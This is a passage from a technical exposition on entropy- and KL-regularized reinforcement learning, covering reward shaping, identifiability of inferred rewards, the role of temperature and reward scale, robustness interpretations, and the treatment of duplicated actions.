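c(s) = γE[Φ(S′) | s, a] − Φ(s) for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so the average potential of the next state cannot either. If prompts arrive independently of the responses, any bonus meets this condition, because we can let −Φ(s) be the expected discounted sum of all bonuses from s onwards, which no response can affect. If responses influence later prompts, most bonuses fail the condition.

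Adding the same bonus at every turn leaves the regularized policy unchanged if the number of turns is fixed. But if a response can end the conversation, a positive bonus per turn favours responses that prolong it, just as an extra point per step made the courier prefer never to set off.

A model generating a response takes one step per word. The state is the prompt plus the words so far, and the chosen word determines the next state. Shaping can move reward from one word to another. Without discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total reward of every complete response changes by −Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the potential of the prompt alone. The word-by-word theorem therefore agrees with the one-step theorem. The way a reward function divides its score among the words doesn't affect the best policy, as long as the totals stay the same up to a constant for each prompt.

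### The same best policy implies the same ordering

For one prompt, the regularized value of any policy π is, as derived earlier,

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

A similar formula holds in tasks of several steps. There, the expected reward of a step equals β log π*(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(S′)]. Now add up these rewards along the runs of some policy π, discounting as usual, and include the entropy bonus −β log π(a|s) at each step. The values of later states cancel, as potentials do under shaping, and only the value of the starting state S₀ remains:

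J_β(π) = E[V(S₀)] − β E[ Σ γᵗ KL( π(·|Sₜ) ‖ π*(·|Sₜ) ) ].

The sum is over steps t, and Sₜ is the state that π visits at step t. A policy therefore loses value only in the states it visits, in proportion to how far its choices there are from the best ones. The same formula holds with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus.

We can check the numbers with a courier that always rides on. At γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the soft value of the depot is 8.92, and the soft-optimal courier sets off from there with probability 0.59. The divergence of always riding from the soft-optimal policy is log(1/0.59) ≈ 0.53 nats at the depot and 0.43 at the bridge, which discounting reduces to 0.39. The regularized value is therefore 8.92 − 0.53 − 0.39 = 8.00. This equals the plain return of "always ride", because a deterministic policy earns no entropy bonus.

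Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the identity for general spaces. Their tasks are undiscounted, so the sum is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over complete runs.

If two rewards have the same π*, the divergence term for every policy is the same under both. Only the first term can differ, and it does not depend on the policy. The regularized values under the two rewards therefore differ by the same constant for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies the same way. Without regularization, a shared best policy does not guarantee this, as the rewards (10, 8, 0) and (10, 2, 0) showed.

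These two rewards give different policies once an entropy bonus is added. At β = 5, the first gives the three actions probabilities of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07, and the second gives 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. An ordinary optimal policy shows which actions are best, and a soft-optimal policy also shows how much worse each of the others is.

The regularized policy also determines how policies rank by expected reward, because shaping and redistribution preserve that ranking. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity in a reward inferred from soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policies is not a problem if the reward is used in the same environment and the model of behaviour is correct. They call the assumption of a correct model unrealistic for human demonstrators.

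The conclusion also requires exact knowledge of the policy. Suppose one reward gives two actions 0.01 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.01. At β = 1, the first action has probability 0.5025 under one reward and 0.4975 under the other. The policies are almost identical, but the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that every model of behaviour that responds continuously to the reward has this problem. Excluding rewards below some minimum size does not solve it, because adding the same large potential to both rewards makes them large without changing either policy. When two policies are both close to indifferent between actions, their similarity is therefore weak evidence that the rewards agree.

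### Other dynamics and other discount factors

These results all assume fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor. Two rewards that give the same regularized policy in one environment can give completely different policies in another.

Skalse and Abate measure disagreement between rewards with a distance from 0 to 1. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 between a non-trivial reward and its negative. They consider any method of inferring rewards that is unaffected by successor redistribution, including methods based on soft-optimal, Boltzmann-rational or ordinary optimal policies. If the transition probabilities change, even in a single state, the distance within each equivalence class reaches 1 in the new environment. Each class also contains rewards with different optimal policies in that environment.

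The size of the change does not matter, which seems odd at first. One would expect a reward learned under slightly wrong probabilities to be slightly wrong. The courier's shortcut shows why this fails. It reaches the bridge with probability 0.75 and otherwise leads back to the depot. Consider two rewards for taking it:

| | Reaching the bridge | Returning to the depot | Expected reward at 0.75 | Expected reward at 0.74 |
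|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1003 | −2997 | 3 | −37 |
| Second reward | −997 | 3003 | 3 | 43 |

When the probability is 0.75, the two rewards are equivalent, so we can't distinguish them from behaviour. If it falls by one percentage point, the shortcut becomes disastrous under the first reward and very attractive under the second. With larger amounts, a smaller change in probability would have the same effect.

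Changing the discount factor has a similar effect through potential shaping. Suppose a reward was shaped for γ = 0.9 and the new agent uses γ = 0.95. The shaped reward can be split as

R + 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ R + 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] − 0.05Φ(s′).

The bracketed term does not change the new agent's optimal policy. The remaining term subtracts 0.05Φ(s′) from the reward each time the agent enters a state s′. If the bridge has a potential of 1000 and the depot 0, the courier loses 50 points on each arrival at the bridge, and delivery is no longer worth the trip. If the bridge's potential is −1000, the courier gains 50 points on each arrival. Waiting at the bridge counts as arriving again, so the courier's best plan is to stay there and never deliver. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance within each class again reaches 1, unless the agent's actions never affect the next state, in which case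 the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

These are worst cases, and a learning algorithm will rarely pick a reward with a gain and a loss in the thousands that offset each other if a simpler one fits the data. Skalse and Abate suggest that one can restrict the analysis to simple rewards if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm is biased toward simple ones. The theorems show that the data alone do not exclude the bad candidates, so excluding them depends on this bias.

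### How much depends on the next state

The shortcut example needs a reward that depends on the result of an action. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, as in the paper by Cao and colleagues, the courier receives the same reward whether or not the shortcut works. Reward then cannot be redistributed between the two outcomes, and Skalse and Abate's theorems about changed transition probabilities no longer apply.

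They warn in their appendix that transfer can still fail, and shaping is one reason. A reward that depends only on states and actions cannot include Φ(s′), so it has to include the average of Φ over next states, computed with the old transition probabilities. Suppose the bridge has a potential of 1000, γ is 0.9, and the shortcut originally works 75% of the time. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 0.75 × 1000 = 675 to the reward for taking the shortcut and subtracts 1000 from every reward at the bridge. If the shortcut now works only half the time, shaping would have to add 450 to leave the policy unchanged. The stored reward still adds 675, which is 225 too much.

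When rewards may depend on the next state, shaping leaves the regularized policy unchanged under any transition probabilities, because γΦ(s′) is evaluated at the state actually reached and the potentials cancel. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and positive scaling are the only changes that preserve preferences between policies in every environment with a given discount factor. At a fixed temperature, shaping is the only change that preserves soft-optimal policies in all these environments.

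The form of the reward therefore determines which ambiguity causes problems in a new environment. Redistribution causes them for rewards that refer to the next state, while potentials averaged under the old probabilities cause them for rewards on states and actions. Restricting the form helps only if the true reward has that form. If a courier is paid on arrival at the bridge, the expected reward for taking the shortcut changes with the odds of getting there, and a reward on states and actions cannot represent this.

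### Learning from two environments

Adding a potential-based term to the reward can leave the policy unchanged in one environment but change it in another, and Cao and colleagues use this to identify the reward. They consider two agents with the same reward on states and actions but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of that agent's unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown values.

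If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant, or show that no single reward fits both agents. The exact condition is that whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ of the state satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(S′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(S′)] for all states and actions,

at least one of them must be constant. Here E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two sets of transition probabilities. The condition says that, apart from constants, no shaping can stay hidden from both agents at once. It fails, for example, if neither agent's actions affect the next state.

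Two couriers at the bridge with different discount factors are enough to see the method at work. Both have β = 1. The one with γ = 0.9 rides on with probability 0.648, and the one with γ = 0.5 with probability 0.9933. Call their soft values at the bridge v₁ and v₂. Both must have the same reward for riding on and the same reward for waiting, so

log 0.648 + v₁ = log 0.9933 + v₂, and

log 0.352 + 0.1v₁ = log 0.0067 + 0.5v₂.

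The solution is v₁ ≈ 10.4 and v₂ ≈ 10.0, which gives a reward of 10 for riding on and 0 for waiting. The constant is also known here, because the task ends on delivery, where the value is zero.

Without an entropy bonus, observing an agent in several environments leaves the scale of the reward undetermined as well. Cao and colleagues contrast their theorem with work by Amin and Singh (2016), who recover rewards only up to a scale and a shift. An observer can recover the scale from a regularized agent because its temperature is known, and an observer who guesses the wrong temperature will infer rewards on the wrong scale.

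This positive result is consistent with the failure of transfer because it concerns rewards that depend only on the state and action, and it uses behaviour from both environments. If rewards can also depend on the next state, two environments are generally too few to identify them. For each state and action, behaviour in an environment reveals at most the average reward under that environment's transition probabilities, and many rewards can share the same two averages. If the discount factor stays the same, no number of environments can rule out shaping. But this ambiguity does not affect the policy in a further environment with the same discount factor, because shaping preserves the policy there too.

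A second environment is sometimes unnecessary if one can assume more about the reward. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can be identified from one environment, up to a constant, if the states are sufficiently connected. Call two states linked if different actions in some third state can lead to one or the other, or if a chain of such links joins them. If transitions are deterministic, a state-only reward is identifiable exactly when all states are linked. With such transitions, one can infer the difference in value between two states from the agent's preference between the actions that lead to them.

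A deadline can also replace the second environment. If the reward stays the same over time, an agent with two steps left chooses differently from one with ten steps left, and comparing their choices gives additional equations for the reward. This requires that the agent can reach every state at a common time and that its routes differ enough in how long it spends in each state.

Measurement errors limit all of these methods. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of their two-environment method depends on how well conditioned its linear equations are. If the two environments are very similar, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the inferred reward. Two couriers with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 would satisfy the theorem, but an observer would need very precise estimates of their behaviour to learn anything from the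 difference.

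## Why the scale of the reward starts to matter

Doubling every reward keeps all policies in the same order by expected reward, but it changes which policy maximizes the regularized objective, because the entropy bonus or KL penalty does not double. With an entropy bonus, the value of a policy is

J_β(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁) + β H(π(·|Sₜ)) ) ].

Multiplying both R and β by a positive number c multiplies J_β by c for every policy, so the optimal policy stays the same. Multiplying only R by c gives c times the objective with reward R and temperature β/c, which generally has a different optimal policy. The optimal policy therefore depends only on the ratio R/β, as in the one-step formula. The same argument works for a KL penalty.

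*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) omits the temperature from its formulas because dividing the reward by the temperature has the same effect.

By the theorem of the previous section, R and cR (with c ≠ 1) give the same policy only if they differ by shaping and redistribution. Their difference is (c − 1)R, so R itself must be the zero reward changed only by shaping and redistribution. Rescaling therefore leaves the policy unchanged only when no policy does better than any other under R.

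A regularized policy therefore determines one more number than the policy ordering does. In the earlier task with two actions and three states, the ordering depends only on the proportions of three numbers. A soft-optimal policy in that task has three free probabilities, one for each state, and these determine the three numbers themselves, in units of β.

### The price of a nat

The temperature is measured in reward per nat, so if the rewards change from dollars to cents, a temperature of 1 dollar per nat must become 100 cents per nat.

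Changing the units of reward without rescaling β changes how the courier at the bridge behaves. With a delivery reward of 10 dollars, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, it rides on with probability 0.65. In cents, delivery pays 1000 and waiting a step is worth about 900. If β stays at 1, the gap is 100 nats, so the courier waits with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, although the task and the pay are the same.

In a one-step task, β is also the marginal gain in expected reward per nat of divergence from the reference, measured at the best policy. If λ = 1/β increases slightly, the best policy's expected reward grows at the rate Var(r), the variance of the reward under that policy, and its divergence from the reference grows at the rate λVar(r). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1/λ = β. Doubling the rewards at a fixed β halves the penalty per nat relative to the rewards, so the best policy moves further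 from the reference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no natural unit, because expected utilities are compared only with each other. A regularized objective weighs reward against entropy or KL divergence, measured in nats, which does not rescale when the reward does. So specifying a regularized objective requires a temperature as well as a reward function.

### Guarding against errors of a fixed size

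The penalty has a second interpretation that makes the role of scale easier to see. Suppose the agent does not trust its rewards. It imagines an adversary who sees the policy and then subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response y. (A negative Δ raises the reward.) The adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

Σ π_ref(y) exp( Δ(y)/β ) ≤ 1.

To find the worst case, put q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β), so that Δ = β log(q/π_ref). The average loss under π is then

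Σ π(y)Δ(y) = β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/q(y) ).

The last sum is never negative, because q sums to at most 1, and it is zero when q = π. The largest reduction in the agent's expected reward that the adversary can cause is therefore β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Maximizing reward minus the KL penalty is thus the same as maximizing worst-case expected reward.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove a version of this for multi-step tasks and any convex penalty. They penalize the adversary for replacing the reward r with r′, instead of setting a limit, and this second penalty depends on (r − r′)/β. They credit Eysenbach and Levine with the first such result, which covered only the entropy bonus. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) describe the set of rewards the adversary can choose from,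 for KL penalties and a wider family of divergences.

Each term of the sum must be at most 1, so the adversary can lower the reward of a response y by at most β log(1/π_ref(y)), however large that reward is. With two possible responses, a uniform reference and β = 1, this maximum is log 2, or about 0.69.

If two actions give rewards of 0.1 and 0, an agent that always takes the first is guaranteed only 0.1 − 0.69 = −0.59. Choosing by coin toss guarantees 0.05, since the penalty is zero. The best policy stays close to the coin toss and takes the first action with probability 0.525. If the rewards are multiplied by 100, always taking the first action guarantees 10 − 0.69 = 9.31, the coin toss guarantees only 5, and the best policy takes the first action with probability 0.99995. The possible error is the same size in both cases, but it is too small to matter relative to the larger rewards.

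If an agent guarded against errors of a given percentage, its β would grow with the rewards and it would behave the same at every scale. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that regularization can express uncertainty about an estimated reward, such as one learned from human preferences. On that view, anyone who rescales the estimate should rescale β by the same factor, because the likely errors scale with the estimate.

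Brekelmans and colleagues also correct a conclusion from the earlier work. Plots by Eysenbach and Levine had suggested that a policy trained with an entropy bonus is not robust even to its own training reward, and that a stronger bonus can make it less robust. This result comes from using entropy instead of a divergence from a normalized reference. Entropy gives each of the n actions a weight of 1 instead of 1/n, so leaving the reward unchanged (Δ = 0) makes the sum above equal to n, which exceeds the limit. With a normalized reference, the sum is exactly 1, so the training reward is in the set, and raising β only enlarges the set.

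Husain and colleagues draw a further conclusion that deserves less weight. They find it unsettling that regularized objectives depart from the utility theory behind ordinary reinforcement learning, and they offer reassurance: the regularized policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for the adversary's reward. For entropy bonuses and KL penalties this is true but nearly empty. The adversary subtracts Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q and V are the soft values, which leaves an expected reward of

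V(s) − γE[V(S′)].

This reward is the zero reward shaped with the potential −V, so every policy is optimal for it. In a one-step task, the adversary brings all responses to the same reward, β log Z. The robustness guarantee still holds despite this objection, but the link to utility theory adds little to the guarantee.

### Continuous rules cannot ignore scale

Replacing the logarithm in the entropy formula with another source of randomness would not avoid the problem, as long as the policy still varies continuously with the reward. Let f be a continuous rule that assigns a policy to each reward function, meaning that small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in the policy. Skalse and Abate prove that if f also ignores positive scaling, so that f(cR) = f(R) for every c > 0, then f gives the same policy for every reward.

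The proof starts from any reward R. As c shrinks towards zero, cR approaches the reward that is zero everywhere, so by continuity f(cR) approaches the policy that f assigns to the zero reward. But f(cR) equals f(R) for every positive c, so f(R) must be that policy. Since R could be any reward, f assigns the same policy to all of them.

Ordinary maximization responds to rewards but ignores their scale, so it can't be continuous in them. Suppose one action has reward t and another has reward 0. Maximization chooses the first with probability 1 when t is positive and 0 when t is negative, however small t is. A soft-optimal policy with β = 1 chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which passes smoothly through 0.5 at t = 0. Near zero, this policy must treat rewards of t and 100t differently, because t is closer to the point of indifference.

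Setting β to the size of the gap between the two rewards makes the policy stochastic and independent of reward scale, but also discontinuous at t = 0. The first action has a probability of 0.73 for every positive t and 0.27 for every negative t.

The theorem still allows a rule to be continuous if it depends on scale only near the zero reward, an option that Skalse and Abate mention and call somewhat unnatural. For example, a rule could set β to the gap or to 0.01, whichever is larger. This rule is continuous, and it is insensitive to scale as long as the gap stays above 0.01. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical method that is insensitive to scale over the range of rewards found in actual use, but such a method must either jump at indifference or become sensitive to scale somewhere close to it.

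### Scaling can change the favoured action

When an agent makes a single choice between two actions and there is no reference policy, scaling the reward changes only how strongly the agent favours the better action. In longer tasks, scaling can also change which action it favours.

Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 1 or go for a reward of 0.5. Going leads to a second choice between two actions that both give a reward of 0, and then the task ends. There is no discounting, and β is 1.

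For a soft-optimal agent, the second choice is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69 because of its entropy. Going is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 and stopping is worth 1, so the agent stops with probability

e¹/(e¹ + e^1.19) ≈ 0.45.

Doubling the rewards makes stopping worth 2 and going worth 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. The value of the second choice stays at 0.69 because both of its actions still give a reward of 0 and its entropy is the same. The agent now stops with probability 0.58.

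A Boltzmann-rational agent uses the ordinary optimal values, which are 1 and 0.5 before the change and 2 and 1 after it. Its probability of stopping rises from 0.62 to 0.73. For this agent, scaling changes only how strongly it favors the better action.

| Rewards multiplied by | Soft-optimal agent stops | Boltzmann-rational agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
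| 10 | 0.987 | 0.993 |

In the first row the rewards are zero, so only the structure of the task matters. The soft-optimal agent gives each of the three complete runs a probability of 1/3. Two of them begin with going, so it stops with probability 1/3. The Boltzmann-rational agent stops with probability 0.5 because the two actions have equal value. As the rewards grow, both agents move towards always stopping, but only the soft-optimal agent starts below 0.5 and has to cross it. It crosses when half a unit of reward times the scaling factor exceeds log 2, which happens at a factor of about 1.39.

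The soft-optimal courier at the fork preferred the worse road for the same reason. When the penalty is a KL divergence from an uneven reference, a reversal can happen even in a single step, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C.

Scaling the reward can also change how policies rank under the regularized objective. "Always stop" has a regularized value of 1, and "go, then toss a coin" has 1.19. Doubling the reward changes these values to 2 and 1.69, which reverses the order. Stopping has the higher expected reward at every scale. Once training includes a penalty, saying that two rewards "rank policies the same way" is therefore ambiguous, because it may hold for expected reward but not for the quantity that training maximizes.

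### Inferring rewards with the wrong temperature

An observer who infers rewards from behaviour usually has to guess the temperature, and a wrong guess puts the rewards on the wrong scale. If the true temperature is β and the observer assumes β′, the observer recovers the true reward multiplied by β′/β, up to shaping and redistribution.

In the stop-go task, suppose an observer sees the agent stop 45% of the time and split its second choice evenly, and knows that the last two actions pay 0. The log odds of stopping are log(0.45/0.55), or about −0.19 before rounding. The soft-optimal model attributes β′ log 2 of the value of going to the entropy of the second choice, so the observer concludes that stopping pays more than going by

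β′(−0.19 + 0.69) = 0.5β′.

With the correct temperature of 1, this gives the true gap of 0.5. Assuming a temperature of 2 gives a gap of 1, which has the right sign but is twice the true size.

Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong temperature is the only error in the model of behaviour that always preserves the ordering of policies by expected reward. The result holds for both soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models. The temperature may even depend on the reward function, so the ordering is still preserved if the agent becomes more careful when the overall stakes are higher. Any other error can change the ordering for some rewards, as it did when the observer applied the Boltzmann-rational model to the soft-optimal courier at the fork.

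A temperature that varies between states is also an error the theorem does not allow. Suppose a person makes two unrelated choices, and in each the better option is worth 1 more. The person is careful in the first choice (β = 0.5) and careless in the second (β = 2). An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers gaps of 2 and 0.5, and so concludes that the first choice matters four times as much as the second, when both matter equally.

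Sensitivity to scale makes it possible to tolerate a wrong temperature. Two rewards that differ only in scale lead to different soft-optimal policies, so an observer who confuses those policies still infers a reward with the right ordering. Under a model of perfectly optimal behaviour, changing the scale does not change which policies are optimal, so this harmless confusion cannot arise. Skalse and Abate prove that such a model tolerates no misspecification at all.

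The preserved ordering is enough for some uses of the inferred reward but not others. Optimizing this reward without a penalty in the same environment gives the right policy. Training with an entropy bonus at the same wrong temperature β′ does too, because the inferred reward is too large by exactly the factor β′/β, so the ratio of reward to temperature is correct.

An inferred reward can rank actions correctly and still lead to the wrong choice when it is added to another reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for stopping and 0.5 for going, but an observer infers a gap of 1 between them. If someone then introduces a penalty of 0.7 for stopping, its true reward falls to 0.3, so going is better. The observer subtracts 0.7 from the inferred gap, gets 0.3, and still recommends stopping. Weighing the gap against the penalty requires knowing the gap's size as well as which action is better.

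### What choices cannot say about different people

The same problem arises in statistical and economic models of choice. Luce showed in 1959 that if the odds between any two options don't depend on what else is available, people choose each option with a probability proportional to some positive weight. Writing each weight as exp(u/β), where u is the option's utility, gives the formula for a one-step soft-optimal policy. McFadden derived the same formula in 1974 from the model with Gumbel shocks described earlier. In that model, the shocks have a standard deviation of about 1.28β, so β measures their spread.

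Researchers can estimate only the ratio u/β from choices, not u and β separately. In practice, they set β to 1 and report the result as utility. This is harmless for one person, whose utilities are all in the same unit. Swait and Louviere showed in 1993 that it is misleading when comparing groups, because a larger coefficient in one group can mean either stronger preferences or less noise.

Suppose two commuters both prefer the train to the bus. The first takes it 73% of the time and the second 88%, so their log odds of taking the train are about 1 and 2. The second may care twice as much about taking the train, or may care equally and decide with half the noise. More observations of the same choice can't show which explanation is correct.

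Ratios within one person remain meaningful because β cancels. If both commuters become indifferent when the train costs 2 dollars more than the bus, the train is worth 2 dollars more to each of them. These amounts can be compared, but the model doesn't determine whether 2 dollars matter as much to one commuter as to the other.

Adding up estimated utilities across people gives extra weight to those who choose consistently. Suppose one commuter who chooses consistently prefers the train, and two who choose less consistently prefer the bus, all with a preference strength of 1. With β = 0.5 for the first and 1.25 for the others, their log odds are 2 for the train and 0.8 each for the bus. The estimated total favours the train by 2 to 1.6, although the true total favours the bus by 2 to 1.

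Swait and Louviere proposed a way to compare some groups anyway. Researchers first test whether the two groups' coefficients are proportional. If they are, researchers can treat the groups as having the same tastes and read the factor of proportionality as the ratio of their noise levels. The test can't confirm that noise explains the factor, because the coefficients would also be proportional if one group cared twice as much about everything and had the same noise level.

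### Reward scale in control experiments

The theory concerns exact solutions, and practical training adds other problems. *Soft Actor-Critic* introduced an algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate soft values, reusing stored experience. Haarnoja and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 and instead multiplied the rewards by a constant, which they had to tune for each simulated robot. They report that no other setting needed tuning. They used 5 for four of the robots, including a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant", and 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid.

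Changing the constant that scales the reward caused two kinds of failure on the ant. When the rewards were too small, the policy became almost uniform and failed to exploit them. When they were too large, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy then became almost deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution because it explored too little.

Only the first failure follows from the objective. Scaling up the rewards has the same effect as lowering the temperature, which can only shift the balance towards reward, so the exact soft-optimal policy never gets less reward in the original units. The second failure arises during learning, because exploration needs randomness even if the final policy needs hardly any. These results date from 2018, and a later version of the algorithm adjusts the temperature automatically.

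Kleuker, Plaat and Moerland (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent*, studied the question on a much larger scale, with more than 500,000 training runs in small environments. Their algorithm has two temperatures, one multiplying a bonus such as entropy and the other multiplying a penalty on the distance between the new policy and the one before the update. Unlike the KL penalty discussed so far, this penalty has a reference that changes with each update, so it slows learning without changing its goal.

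In the main experiments they trained agents on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part pendulum, catching a falling object, and navigating a grid world that requires deliberate exploration. For each pair of penalties they tried 784 combinations of the two temperatures. When the penalties were entropy and KL divergence, the good combinations formed an L shape on the plot of results, so enough of one could largely replace the other, though some regularization was necessary in every case.

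Few temperature combinations worked well. The entropy-KL pair had a robustness score of about 0.07, which is meant to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen combination reaches at least 90% of the normalized return. The most robust pair of penalties scored 0.14, and the least robust scored 0.0001. These scores depend on the range of temperatures searched, so they are more useful for comparing penalties than as probabilities.

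To isolate the effect of scale, Kleuker and colleagues multiplied CartPole's rewards by different constants, producing versions with maximum returns from 5 to 1000. They trained agents on each version with 841 pairs of temperatures. For each of the two temperatures, they recorded the lowest value at which learning succeeded when the other was too low to matter. (The paper's text defines success as a normalized return of at least 0.85, but the threshold in a figure caption is 0.75.) Both minimum temperatures grew linearly with the maximum return.

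The ratio R/β predicts this result. Multiplying the rewards and both temperatures by the same number multiplies the whole objective of each policy update by that number, so the update should stay the same. The experiment was still informative, because the neural networks only approximate the values and other settings, such as the learning rate, need not adapt to the size of the rewards. The linear relationship appeared in CartPole despite these complications. Below the minimum, the exact solution would be excellent but the agent does not find it, so the minimum reflects a difficulty in learning, as does the ant's failure with large rewards.

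Kleuker and colleagues suggest using the relationship to choose a range of temperatures to search. This is sound for rescaled copies of one task, but the maximum return can be misleading across different tasks because it can change when the best temperature does not. For example, adding 100 to every reward in a task of fixed length raises the maximum return but leaves the regularized policy the same, so the temperature should not change. The differences in value between actions are a better guide, though they are harder to know before training. Their experiments covered only small environments and short training, and they leave open whether the pattern holds in larger environments.

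## How the action set and the reference policy act as extra reward

Since −KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals H(π) plus the expected value of log π_ref, the KL-regularized objective can be written as

E[ r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x) ] + β H(π).

An agent with reward r and a KL penalty behaves exactly like an agent with an entropy bonus and the reward r + β log π_ref. The added term does not depend on the policy, so the sum is an ordinary reward function and the earlier theorems apply to it. Multiplying r by a constant does not change the added term.

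In the example with responses A, B and C, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At β = 1 the combined rewards are −0.36, −0.39 and −1.00, so A is the most likely response. Doubling r changes the combined rewards to −0.36, 0.61 and 1.00, which makes C the most likely. Doubling the original combined rewards instead would keep A the most likely, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13.

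Doubling the combined reward doubles r and squares the reference probabilities. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, treat the exponent on the reference probabilities as a separate setting. They show that adding more of the reference's log-probability to the reward is the same as raising the reference to a higher power. With an exponent of 0, the reference becomes uniform and only the entropy bonus is left.

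The same rewriting works token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). *TreeBoN* (2024) shows this using the step-by-step model of text generation in *From r to Q* (2024). The reward for each token is then β times its log-probability under the reference policy, with r added for the last token.

### Duplicated actions

A plain entropy bonus has no reference term, but the way the designer lists the actions has a similar effect. Suppose two actions are equally good, so each gets a probability of 1/2. If the designer lists one of them twice, the agent can't do anything new, but each of the three entries now gets 1/3, so the duplicated action gets 2/3 in total.

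In general, m copies of an action with reward r have a total weight of

m exp(r/β) = exp( (r + β log m)/β ),

so they act like a single action with a bonus of β log m. This bonus does not grow with the reward. If the duplicated action is worse by 0.5 and β is 1, its two copies still get 0.55 of the probability, because log 2 ≈ 0.69 exceeds 0.5. Doubling the rewards reduces their share to 0.42. Without regularization, duplicates don't affect which actions are best.

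Under a KL penalty, the total weight of the copies is exp(r/β) times their total reference probability. If the reference gives 1/2 to the single action and 1/4 to each copy, equal rewards leave the copies with 1/2 between them, as before the duplication. If the reference is uniform over the three entries, the copies again get 2/3. The KL penalty therefore cancels the effect of duplication only if the reference splits the original action's probability among its copies.

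### Red buses and blue buses

Choice theorists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, a version of an objection Debreu raised in 1960. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Luce's condition requires the odds between car and red bus to stay at 1 to 1, so the car's share drops to 1/3. Keeping the car at 1/2 and giving each bus 1/4 would change those odds to 2 to 1, so a rule that treats the two buses as one option must violate Luce's condition. A KL-regularized policy can violate it because its reference can change when the list of actions does.

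Pitis (2026) shows in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that, with at least three actions, three assumptions together imply both the exponential formula and the entropy bonus: Luce's condition, a matching condition on the value of a set of options, and the requirement that better actions be likelier and better options never lower the value. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose. Valuing choice is reasonable for an agent that may learn more before it acts, but less so when the options are duplicates. Removing the blue bus lowers the commuter's value by β log(3/2), or about 0.41β, although the red bus is just as good.

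Pitis accepts this limit and gives a language model as an example. If a model chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer, all with equal rewards, the different answer gets about 9% of the probability. The nested logit model, a remedy from economics, groups similar options and uses a lower temperature within a group than between groups. If the temperature within the paraphrase group is half that between groups, the paraphrases count as √10 ≈ 3.2 options instead of ten, and the different answer gets 24%. As the inner temperature approaches zero, the different answer's share approaches 50%.

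People do not seem to treat near-duplicates as separate options either. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked online participants to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The exponential formula predicts that the left share falls to 23%, but 41% went left. The researchers' own model predicts no change. It divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are, which amounts to a KL penalty with a reference that gives less probability to routes with many near-duplicates. Only 37 people saw the larger set, so the result counts against the exponential formula but can't show that similar routes have no effect.

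In fine-tuning, a suitable reference policy solves only part of the problem. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) points out that the usual methods of estimating rewards from human preferences also assume Luce's condition, which near-synonyms such as "cat" and "feline" violate, so the reward may be wrong before any penalty applies.

### States with many actions

An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the uniform policy differ by the constant β log n for a choice among n actions. If n differs between states, the entropy bonus gives extra reward for visiting states with many actions, and the agent can seek out those states.

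*Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that can finish at once or go to a junction with n equally good exits. Both first moves earn the same reward, and there is no discounting. The agent gives all n + 1 complete runs the same probability, so it finishes at once with probability 1/(n + 1).

Their remedy is to divide the temperature in each state by log n, the difference between the largest and smallest possible entropy in that state. The entropy bonus in any state is then at most β.

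| Exits at the junction | Finishes at once, entropy bonus | Finishes at once, divided temperature | Finishes at once, KL to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The remedy makes the pull toward the junction constant but does not remove it. It also does not correct for duplicate actions within a state, because equally good entries in the action set get equal probability at every temperature.

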